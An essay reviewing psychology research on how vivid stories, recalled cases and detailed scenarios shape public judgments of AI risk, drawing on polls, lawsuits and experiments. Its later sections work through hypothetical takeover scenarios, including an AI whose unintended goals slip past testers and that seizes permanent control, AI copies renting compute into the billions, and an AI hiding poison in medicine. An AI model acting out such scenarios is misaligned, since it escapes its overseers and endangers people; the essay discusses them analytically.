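Remembering something may make it seem more important. In *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, Murphy, Stefanidi and Brewer (2025) had 103 students study 20 scientific theories. The students then read each theory's definition, tried to recall its name, and rated its importance for our understanding of the world from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the theories whose names they recalled 67 and the others 61. Most of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how familiar each student had been with each theory beforehand. In a second experiment, with 205 students, the gap was about 5 points, and half of it disappeared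 after a similar adjustment.

Students may simply have remembered the theories they already considered important. To check this, Murphy and colleagues had half the students in the second experiment rate each theory while studying it as well as after trying to recall it. The later ratings showed the same gap in both halves. The gap shrank when students only had to recognise the answer, as one would expect if people treat success or failure at difficult recall as a sign of importance. But students were not randomly assigned to remember or forget a theory, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Scientific theories are also very different from dangers. Still, if the same thing happens with risks, someone who can easily recall the agent that deleted a company's records would rank AI a little higher on a list of problems, however likely they think another such case is.

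Agenda-setting is the larger-scale version of this idea, the claim that the news influences which issues people think about more than their opinions on those issues. McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking of the main issues closely matched how much news coverage each issue received, with a correlation above 0.9. But reporters and voters might both have been responding to the same events. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) addressed this problem with an experiment in which local residents watched a week of television news that the researchers had edited to include extra stories on a particular problem, such as weaknesses in American defence. Viewers generally ranked the added problem higher by the end of the week.

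This research predicts that coverage of AI will make people rank it as a more important problem even if they do not think harm has become more likely. A campaigner who wants attention for AI could count that as success, but it would not teach people how large the danger is.

### How important the public finds AI

The survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used, in which AI ranked low among public problems, took place in June 2025 and covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic Foundation, the non-profit behind it, works to make responsible AI a public priority, and its announcement, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), presents the results as evidence that the public is ready to act. The low ranking is somewhat more believable because it does not help the foundation's argument.

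Two months later the Raine lawsuit became news. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement on extinction, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the first international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then rose when stories about chatbots and suicide became prominent. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the rise to the stories being easy to recall and to parents being able to imagine the same thing happening in their own family.

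The search data show that people wanted to know more, at least for a while. Google reports a phrase's popularity relative to its own peak, so "close to zero" partly reflects how high the peak was. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that searches are volatile and may not predict lasting engagement. No one asked the people searching how common they thought such deaths were, so the data cannot show that the coverage distorted their estimates. Focus groups held in October 2025 to accompany the message test give better evidence that people remembered the cases. Participants kept bringing up Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida whose mother had sued the chatbot company Character.AI after his death.

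Polls since then suggest that AI has become more important to the public. In December 2025, 63 per cent of American voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Among voters under 30, the rise was 13 points. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* described another American poll, in which AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues but had risen more than any other in the previous year. In June 2026, Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* described a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

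These results shouldn't be read as a single rising trend, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. AI can also rank lower on a list of 39 issues than on a short one, and asking about worries over the next five years favours a technology that people expect to grow. Comparisons within a single poll, such as the Fox figures, are safer.

In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried about people using AI to harm others. In October, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans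 say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and most also rated economic growth as highly important. These respondents rated each goal separately, unlike in the ranking exercises, where putting one problem higher means putting another lower.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota interviewed for that article, mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which robots kill people, and could also picture a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway near him. Although the film had given him an image of catastrophe, his own work led him to worry most about his job.

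None of these polls can separate the effect of particular stories from that of other changes. More people were using AI, employers were talking about replacing staff, and the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Arguments over data centres had entered the midterm election campaigns, drawing voters' attention to AI for reasons that had little to do with chatbots or extinction. A more direct test would have been to repeat the June 2025 survey, word for word, a few weeks after the Raine story broke.

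### Stories that spread because people repeat them

Readers pass news stories on, and editors watch which ones they pass on. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this can become a loop, which they call an availability cascade. Someone voices a concern, and others hear it often enough that examples come easily to mind. The danger then seems more plausible, so more people mention it, which makes the examples even easier to recall.

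Kuran and Sunstein identify two reasons why people join a cascade. Someone who knows little about a danger may sensibly assume that so many worried people must know something. Others keep their doubts to themselves because they do not want to look callous or foolish. For example, someone who thinks chatbots have probably helped more lonely teenagers than they have harmed may decide not to say so in a conversation about a dead child. People who hear only worry then take this as evidence that nobody disagrees. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", activists, politicians or companies who understand the process and try to start a cascade.

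Their most familiar case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump. Publicity about it in the late 1970s led to evacuations and then to a national law on toxic waste, although Kuran and Sunstein judged the evidence of harm to residents' health to be weak. They thought a cascade could also be useful, by drawing attention to a danger that officials had neglected. They proposed that experts compare risks before a government acts on the one in the headlines.

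Concern about hypothetical dangers can spread in a similar way. In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised possible hazards and held back some of their own experiments. At first they won praise, but as the argument grew, the most frightening scenarios received the most publicity. Many people lost sight of the fact that the dangers were hypothetical, and some turned on the scientists who had raised them. AI researchers who warn about catastrophe are in a comparable position, although the comparison isn't evidence for or against their warnings.

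If people discount what they hear from the media, Pachur's findings give reason to doubt that cascades work mainly by inflating people's estimates of how often something happens. But Pachur also suggested that people may need to know where an example came from in order to discount it. Once a story has passed through a newspaper, a podcast and a friend, its source may no longer be traceable, and it may start to feel like something the friend knows at first hand. Exemplars also have their strongest effects on impressions of what other people think, and those impressions make people join in or stay quiet. Mistaken beliefs about how worried others are could therefore drive a cascade, even if each person's own estimate of the danger changes little.

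Publicity can also lead to more lawsuits. A parent who reads about one may recognise what happened in their own family and call a lawyer, so the recent run of complaints against OpenAI could reflect more harm, more people coming forward about old harm, or both. Readers cannot tell which from a count of the lawsuits, or from remembering that there have been many.

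## Vivid stories and individual victims

The AI stories that spread usually involve a person, a place and something going badly wrong, and many people who write about AI risk assume that such stories also persuade. A message is vivid if it is concrete, emotionally engaging and easy to picture. The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to respond more strongly to one named sufferer than to a statistic about many. A film of a burning power station can be vivid without naming anybody, and a court record can name a victim in dull prose. Writers often treat vividness and the identifiable victim effect as a single idea because naming a sufferer is the easiest way to make a message vivid.

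Suppose a newspaper wants to warn that police facial recognition sometimes picks out the wrong person. It could print the error rate, or it could describe a man whom officers arrested in front of his children because a program had matched his face to a thief's. In theory, the story works better because readers are more likely to notice and finish it, and because they picture the arrest and feel anger or pity. They should also remember the man when they would have forgotten the percentage, which matters if people judge danger by the cases they recall. And they should argue back less, partly because absorption in a story, which psychologists call transportation, takes up their attention, and partly because it is awkward to dispute what happened to someone.

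Any of these steps can fail while the others work. A reader might be upset by the arrest and still think such errors are rare. Researchers have measured imagery, emotion, recall and counter-arguing, but rarely all in the same experiment. Attention is harder to study because experimenters usually pay participants to read to the end.

### Four AI harms, each told in two ways

The closest test on AI is an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Ward's team wrote short stories about four risks: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The team drafted the stories with ChatGPT in June 2023 and edited them for consistency, so that the two versions would differ as little as possible apart from the victim. They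 recruited 1,794 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia through an online panel. Each person read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

Concern rose after all of the stories, though without a control group nobody can tell how much of the rise the stories caused. It rose 0.06 points more on the concern scale when the story had an individual victim. If the two versions had the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than two experiments out of a hundred (p = 0.016).

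A rough effect size follows from these figures. When $N$ people are split evenly between two versions, $d$ is about $2z/\sqrt{N}$, where $z$ is the gap divided by its standard error. A p-value of 0.016 corresponds to a $z$ of about 2.4, so

$$d \approx \frac{2 \times 2.4}{\sqrt{1794}} \approx 0.11$$

The figure is about half the size of a small effect, which means about 54 per cent of the people who read about one victim would end up more concerned than the average person who read the statistics. The figure would be somewhat lower if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier answers.

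The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was a hypothetical story about the future, while the team had based the other victim stories on news reports. The result shows that a hypothetical story can raise concern, but not that invented cases work better than real ones, since a nerve agent is also deadlier than a deepfake and may be more frightening however a writer presents it.

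### Did vividness cause the concern?

Participants also rated how vivid their story was and how controllable the risk seemed. The individual victims made the stories more vivid, and Ward's team used a mediation analysis to ask whether this accounted for the extra concern. (One figure caption in the team's summary has the vividness result the other way round, but the text and the analysis agree with each other, so the caption is presumably a slip.) Mediation analysis splits an effect into a part that runs through some measured step and a part that does not:

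$$\text{total effect} = a \times b + c'$$

Here $a$ is how much the victim version raised vividness ratings, $b$ is how much concern increased with vividness among people who read the same version, and $c'$ is the remaining effect. In Ward's data, about 0.04 of the 0.06 points came through vividness and almost none through perceived control. The remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant, and the team concluded that vividness fully explained the effect.

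That conclusion depends on $b$ being a causal effect, which the experiment cannot establish. Participants were randomly assigned to read about a victim or not, so the team can be confident that the victim version raised vividness ratings. But how vivid each person found the story was not randomly assigned. Someone with a strong imagination may both picture the story more clearly and worry more about AI in general. Someone else may call the story vivid because it upset them. The victim version may also have been more believable or aroused more sympathy, in which case the team would wrongly attribute their effects to vividness.

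"Fully" is also too strong. The remaining 0.02 has a standard error of 0.03, so the data are compatible with values from about −0.04 to 0.08, which includes the entire effect.

A better test would vary vividness directly, using four versions of each story: a vivid account of one victim, a dull account of one victim, vivid statistics and dull statistics. If vividness is the cause, a vivid account of a thousand wrongful arrests should raise about as much concern as a vivid account of one, and a dull account of one man's arrest should raise little more concern than dull statistics.

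### One hungry child

Most research on individual victims concerns charity. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people in a Pennsylvania student centre five dollars each to fill in a survey about technology. Participants then received a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters contained facts about hunger in Africa, and others a photograph and short description of a little girl. People gave $1.17 on average after reading the facts and $2.83 after reading about the girl, a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations.

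Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In that half, donations to the girl fell to $1.36, while donations in response to the facts barely changed, at $1.26. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking analytically reduces sympathy for individuals without creating any for large numbers of victims. They got a similar drop in another experiment when they put the statistics next to the girl's story. If the same happened with AI, a journalist who followed a moving case with the base rate would lose much of the case's effect on readers, though they might end up better informed.

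The experiment gave only weak support to the idea that emotion was responsible. People who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the facts. Feelings and donations were more strongly correlated among those who read about her without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other three groups), but this evidence is only suggestive.

The two letters also differed in almost every way, so the donors may have been responding to information about the girl rather than to her being a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already tried to remove this problem. They asked for donations to build a house for a needy family, telling some people that the charity had already selected the family and others that it would select one later. Neither group learned anything about the family, but people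 gave more when the charity had already chosen. The results were similar in a game in which players could give money to others who had lost theirs and whom they knew only by a number. A number is not vivid, so if these results are right, people can favour a particular victim for reasons unrelated to vividness.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) reached a compatible conclusion when they compared four possible causes of the identifiable victim effect, including vividness. They found most support for the proportion of people at risk who are saved. Rescuing a child from a well saves everyone at risk there, whereas a road safety measure that saves ten people a year saves a tiny share of all drivers.

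### How the victim effect has held up

Later and larger studies have mostly found much smaller effects. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results on the identifiable victim effect and found an average correlation of 0.05 (a $d$ of about 0.1). The effect seemed reliable mainly for a single victim, especially a photographed child in poverty who was not to blame for it. In the largest study, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same collection with a method that adjusts for unpublished null results and estimated the true correlation at 0.002. The data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

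Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiments about the girl. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, in the same replication database as the letter task, lists theirs as the only attempt and as a failure, with an estimated effect of zero. Their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas the original participants gave real money, and the effect may depend on this. Another team, working with 1,835 Americans, repeated an experiment in which Kogut and Ritov had compared one sick child with a group of eight. Neither the number of children nor their names and photographs changed how much people said they would give, though these donations were also hypothetical.

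The identifiable victim effect has not appeared reliably in studies of real donations either. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review by Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, who found that the effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before the results are known. Donors did give more when a charity asked them to decide how much they would give to help one person before asking them about a whole group.

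There is somewhat better evidence for a related claim, that people help less as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found this effect, called compassion fade. But analyses based on published studies tend to overstate effects, and compassion fade does not show that naming the victim matters.

Ward's effect of 0.11 is close to Lee and Feeley's uncorrected average. Participants can express concern without giving up any money, so the effect on concern might differ from the effect on donations. Still, it would be surprising if a first experiment on AI had found a robust effect when the effect has mostly disappeared elsewhere.

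### Whether vivid messages persuade

Psychologists have doubted the general claim about vividness for much longer. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed laboratory studies and found that vivid messages usually persuaded people no better than plain ones. Case histories did tend to persuade better than statistics, but Taylor and Thompson thought the reason might be that people use statistics poorly, not that the cases were vivid. They suspected that vividness would matter most when messages compete for attention, as they do on a phone but not in most laboratories. Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988) found that people expect vivid messages to persuade others even when they aren't persuaded themselves. Campaigners choosing between two drafts could easily overestimate the vivid one in the same way.

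Vivid detail can also draw attention to the wrong thing. Smith and Shaffer (2000) found that it helped people take in a message when it illustrated the main argument and hindered them when it did not. In a story about a chatbot that agreed with a suicidal teenager, describing the chatbot's cheerful tone helps explain how the harm came about, while describing the teenager's bedroom might move readers more without explaining the harm.

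*Facts Tell, Stories Sell?* (Vandeberg, Meppelink and colleagues, 2022) tested two of the supposed steps separately. The study used four texts of about 1,650 words on childhood vaccination, two arguing for it and two against. In each pair, one text told a mother's story and the other explained the same matters impersonally. All four mentioned the same twelve measles symptoms and twelve vaccine side effects. The 418 readers found the stories far more story-like and felt more absorbed in them, so the texts differed as intended.

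People who read the stories did not recall the information more easily or see the risks as larger, though both would be expected if stories persuade through the availability heuristic. The text's argument had a large effect on perceived risk, but presenting it as a story had no detectable effect. Further analysis suggested that readers argued less with the anti-vaccination text when it was a story, so Vandeberg and colleagues registered their predictions and tested this in a second experiment with 403 people. The difference was no longer significant. People who already had doubts about vaccines argued less with the text in either form.

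Vandeberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why other studies have found effects. Earlier experiments often used several stories instead of one, and invented diseases that nobody had an opinion about. Most adults have heard about measles vaccines for years but may know much less about AI-designed pathogens, so the vaccination result does not rule out an effect for AI. It also suggests that a single story will have less effect on readers who have already made up their minds.

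Vandeberg and colleagues discuss other meta-analyses, which find that stories provoke less resistance on average. These also suggest that stories act mainly on people's intentions, through emotion, while statistics act more on beliefs and attitudes. That difference could reconcile some of the conflicting results. It would also mean that a story might persuade someone to sign a petition about chatbots without changing their view of how dangerous chatbots are.

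Stronger emotions do not always change people's views or behavior. In an experiment with 972 people, some participants read a news report about extreme flooding in a country they were likely to feel attached to. They reacted more emotionally than those who read about flooding elsewhere or about climate change in general, but they did not see the risk as greater, support different policies or behave differently.

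### When a concrete case worries people less

Concrete descriptions of AI can reduce concern. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) reports a survey of technology students who rated their concern about some risks described in plain statements and others presented in everyday scenarios. Their concern about privacy averaged 3.98 when the questionnaire named the risk directly and 3.14 when it appeared in a story about a smart home. Across all the risks, the averages were 3.70 and 3.10. One explanation is that a smart home is also convenient, and students had to notice the privacy problem themselves. Stories about victims usually make the harm clear because it has already happened.

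Stories may be more useful for showing people harms they had not thought of. In *Speculative Model Risk in Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Schumacher and Rammouz (2025) asked people to suggest ways medical AI systems could cause harm. Those who had read stories about the systems spread their answers fairly evenly over thirteen types of harm. Among those who had not, 58.3 per cent of the answers concerned privacy or well-being. The range of harms people name is closer to a measure of understanding than a concern rating is, though people may name a harm without being able to explain it.

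### Stories about the reader's own life

A reader who feels sorry for a stranger may still think that nothing similar could happen to them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by making each participant the main character. Their system asked people about their circumstances, wrote the opening of a story about their own life, and offered short continuations as they wrote the rest. One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, used the scenario of a 14-month wait for a specialist to illustrate cuts to science funding. Another, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Both compared writing with the system to reading an expert's story on the same topic, and to using the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

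| Topic and comparison | Psychological closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites, against expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites, against irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The figures are differences measured in standard deviations. Psychological closeness is how near and relevant to their own lives people felt the risk was. It rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but support for policy rose substantially only in the satellite experiment.

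The expert's story about science funding was a traditional individual case, about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new treatment. Compared with irrelevant writing, it made science funding feel about 0.44 standard deviations closer to readers, but left support for funding slightly lower, by 0.06. These are rough estimates from subtracting one row of the table from another. Readers could evidently feel that an issue affected their lives without changing their minds about it.

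Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. Among people who knew little about science funding, the system shifted attitudes by 0.32 compared with the expert's story and by 0.21 compared with irrelevant writing. It had almost no effect on the others. The researchers also changed how they measured attitudes between experiments, which makes the results harder to compare. They measured everything immediately after the writing, so it is unknown whether the changes lasted.

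They also ran mediation analyses, but were more cautious about them than Ward's team. They said the analysis could not show that closeness caused the change in attitudes, because they had not randomly assigned closeness. So they calculated how strong a hidden common cause of closeness and attitudes would have to be to explain the result away. For science funding, it would have to create a correlation of about 0.4 between the parts of closeness and attitudes that the analysis left unexplained.

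The 14-month wait was among the details participants praised most often and among those they criticised most often, because it helped some people imagine the problem and gave others a specific claim to reject. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so interested in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy, which accounted for about 13 per cent of the complaints in the science experiment. In the satellite experiment, some participants said that the story never explained how the attack had caused the disruption. A vivid story about losing a job to AI could easily leave out how the employer's system worked and which law might have helped.

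### Extinction has no victims yet

Present AI harms have real victims whom writers can describe, but AI-caused extinction has not happened. To apply this research to existential risk, a writer has to invent a victim, use a victim of a lesser harm, or ask readers to imagine themselves as victims.

Ward's nerve-agent story takes the first route. It illustrates a person misusing AI to make a weapon, but it does not show how humanity could permanently lose control of AI. A story that did would need a lot of invented plot. Borrowing a real victim, as with the Raine case, avoids the invention but leaves readers to supply most of the reasoning that connects the case to extinction.

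Theories of the victim effect differ on whether extinction should move people. Small and Loewenstein's experiments suggest that it should not, because people give less when the victims have not yet been determined, while the proportion theory suggests that it should, because extinction would kill everyone. Extinction would also kill the reader, who is an identifiable victim. But Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction do not connect with the reader's own life, and that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. A version of the As-If Machine could test whether a personal story overcomes this, but if some participants could not believe in a satellite failure, more would probably not believe in human extinction.

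Ward's team recognised the difficulty and still recommended making existential risks vivid. Their example of what to avoid was a task associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which someone asks an AI to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to its cells. They thought it hard to see why this would be dangerous, and preferred a description of AI systems that earn money and use it to rent more computers until there are billions of copies of them. One reader replied that the strawberry came from a discussion of a technical problem, how to get a powerful machine to do one thing safely, and was never meant to alarm anybody. The reader added that concern is a poor target unless people also come to understand something true. The team, whose experiment had measured concern but not understanding, accepted the point about the strawberry.

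## Detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe

The story of AI systems multiplying into the billions is easier to follow than the strawberry task because it includes some of the steps between a clever program and a disaster. But any of those steps might not happen, so the story is less likely to come true than the general claim that AI will somehow cause a disaster, though people often judge it more likely.

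The conjunction rule covers this. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

because every case in which both happen is a case in which $A$ happens. The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed combination of events more probable than one of its parts.

The standard demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a bright, outspoken single woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

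Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each description fitted their picture of Linda. Students' rankings of how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group almost exactly matched other students' rankings by probability (a correlation of 0.98). When Tversky and Kahneman removed the character sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the combination as less probable than its parts.

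Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. They changed the option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training helped more. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the error.

Other psychologists argued that the error would disappear if the question were about numbers of people. Kahneman and one of these critics, Ralph Hertwig, ran a joint study in 2001, with mixed results. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, each of whom answered one version of the question. Adding a detail raised estimates for one character but not for another.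 On average, participants estimated that 10 out of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, while those asked about feminist bank tellers estimated 19, a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations. For James, the rebellious son of artists, the average estimates were 18 in 100 for Republicans and 15 in 100 for people who were both Republicans and artists.

### Adding a cause

Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in forecasts. In 1982 they asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the next year, and others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The first group's average estimate was 2.2 per cent and the second's was 3.1 per cent. They put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Those asked about a complete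 break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave it an average probability of 0.14 per cent, while those asked about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break gave 0.47 per cent.

The two estimates cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which one is wrong. People asked about a flood may not have thought of earthquakes, in which case their estimate of 2.2 per cent was too low. Detail in a story about AI could likewise make an estimate too high or correct one that was too low.

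An added cause can be a motive rather than an earlier event. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank possible findings by likelihood. Only 23 per cent ranked "killed one of his employees" above "is a drug addict". When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50 per cent ranked it higher, although the longer statement excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found that an added cause raises an event's apparent likelihood most when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely, and would not have occurred to people anyway.

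### Five steps and five routes

Suppose a story of AI catastrophe has five steps. A company builds an AI that is better than people at AI research, the AI has goals its makers did not intend, the testers miss this, the company puts it in charge of important systems, and it uses that position to take control permanently. A reader might give each step an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then

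$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A reader who finds each step of a scenario likely could easily conclude that the whole scenario is likely, even when the probabilities they assign to the steps imply that it will probably not happen.

The opposite error is to reject the story and then reject the risk. Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

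$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one occurring is about 23 per cent. A critic who proves that one route is impossible lowers that chance to about 19 per cent. A route can have a 5 per cent chance even if each of its five steps is slightly more likely than not, since $0.55^5$ is about 0.05.

Most routes to an AI catastrophe require AI to become far more capable, so they are unlikely to be independent. Five routes with a 5 per cent chance each could give an overall chance as low as 5 per cent if they always occurred together. An objection to something the routes share therefore lowers the estimated risk much more than an objection to one of them.

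Tversky and Kahneman warned that thinking in scenarios makes people favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many ways, each unlikely, such as a careful plan failing. Worried people see safe AI development as a long plan that fails if any part of it goes wrong, while sceptics see an AI takeover that way, because it fails if anyone notices and intervenes. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, both groups risk being too confident in whichever plan they are picturing.

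### Listing the ways it could happen

In *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis $H$ rather than its alternative $A$ is

$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

where $s$, the support, is the strength of the evidence a person can bring to mind for each. Listing the particular ways in which $H$ could happen, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, usually raises $s(H)$. The list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make ones they already knew about more prominent.

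Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compared judging probability to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the map becomes more detailed. They gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Some doctors estimated the chances of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", which received 50 per cent on average. Others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Their estimate for gastroenteritis, one of the original two diagnoses, was 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the first group.

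In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians read about a man admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of only one outcome. The average answers were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for dying later within a year, 55 per cent for living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for living longer than that. The man could have only one of these outcomes, but the chances added up to 164 per cent. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his stay or die during it, the answers added up to 99 per cent. So people gave too little weight to possibilities that nobody had spelled out, rather than simply exaggerating whatever the researchers asked about.

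Unpacking could move estimates of AI risk in either direction. Suppose someone's support for "AI will cause a catastrophe" is 1 and their support for "it will not" is 9, which gives a probability of 10 per cent. If an article describes four routes to catastrophe and this doubles the support for it, the estimate rises to 2/11, or 18 per cent. If the article also describes ways things could go well, such as tests that catch the problem or governments that slow development, and this raises the support for "it will not" from 9 to 16, the estimate drops to 2/18, or 11 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Redelmeier and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors unpack the alternatives as well and compare possibilities described in similar detail.

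Which examples are listed also matters. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples left probability estimates unchanged, while listing unusual ones lowered them. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". They seem to think about the listed examples instead of the more obvious ones.

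People judge an event slightly more likely when the examples listed for it are varied. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 people. One question asked how likely a random person was to go on holiday to "Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country", and a more varied version replaced Switzerland and Germany with Portugal and Ireland. Across twelve such questions in the first experiment, the varied lists averaged 6.5 on an 11-point scale and the similar ones 5.9, while questions without examples fell between the two. The effect appeared even when people were asked about a lottery player who held every ticket above 50, and the question mentioned tickets 57, 74 and 89 instead of 70, 72 and 74. The experiments did not establish why. A list of AI dangers consisting of a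 designed pathogen, a failed power grid and a gradual surrender of control might therefore seem slightly more probable than a list of three cyberattacks.

### Imagining the event

Imagining a single outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when people explained how an event might happen, and attributed it to the causes people invented. Carroll argued that imagining the event was enough because it then came to mind more easily. In other experiments, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested afterwards believed more strongly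 that it could happen to them.

Trying to imagine something that is hard to picture may make it seem less likely. In one experiment, students imagined catching an invented disease. This made the disease seem more likely if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and less likely if they were vague or internal, such as an inflamed liver. This is fairly weak evidence, because the result depends on how easy imagining feels, and effects of that kind have done badly in recent replications. But it suggests that asking sceptical people to "just imagine" a superintelligence taking over could make them more sceptical.

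### "But why wouldn't you just ..."

The programmer Jeff Kaufman ran into this difficulty while talking to people who did not think superintelligence deserved priority. They often asked for an example. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (Kaufman, 2017), he collected five standard ones and wrote that he had never seen one where he could see how it might happen. Besides the paperclip machine, they were:

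- an AI that turns all available resources into computers for calculating digits of pi, and removes any humans who might interfere
- an AI that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease by building so many robotic laboratories that it damages the biosphere
- a drug-design system, told to reduce cancer, that hides a delayed poison in a popular medicine so that people die before they can develop the disease
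- Turry, a machine for writing marketing notes that kills everybody and covers the Earth with stacks of paper reading "We love our customers".

Kaufman complained that each of these scenarios invites the reply "but why wouldn't you just ...", and that critics then lose interest. A reader can ask why the drug company would not check what the molecule does, or why anyone would give a note-writing machine such an open-ended goal. Kaufman added that other existential risks do not have this problem because it is easy to describe what could happen and how bad it would be.

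Tim Urban, who wrote the Turry story, anticipated some of these objections. The engineers have a rule against connecting the machine to the internet, so Urban explains that they feared their competitors and meant to connect it for only an hour. This answers one objection and makes the story more coherent, but less probable, because something else now has to happen. It also gives critics something new to question.

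Lists like Kaufman's might also do harm in the way Sloman and colleagues describe. Someone who reads about paperclips, pi and stacks of thank-you notes may think of AI catastrophe as that sort of event, and judge it less likely than they would have with no examples.

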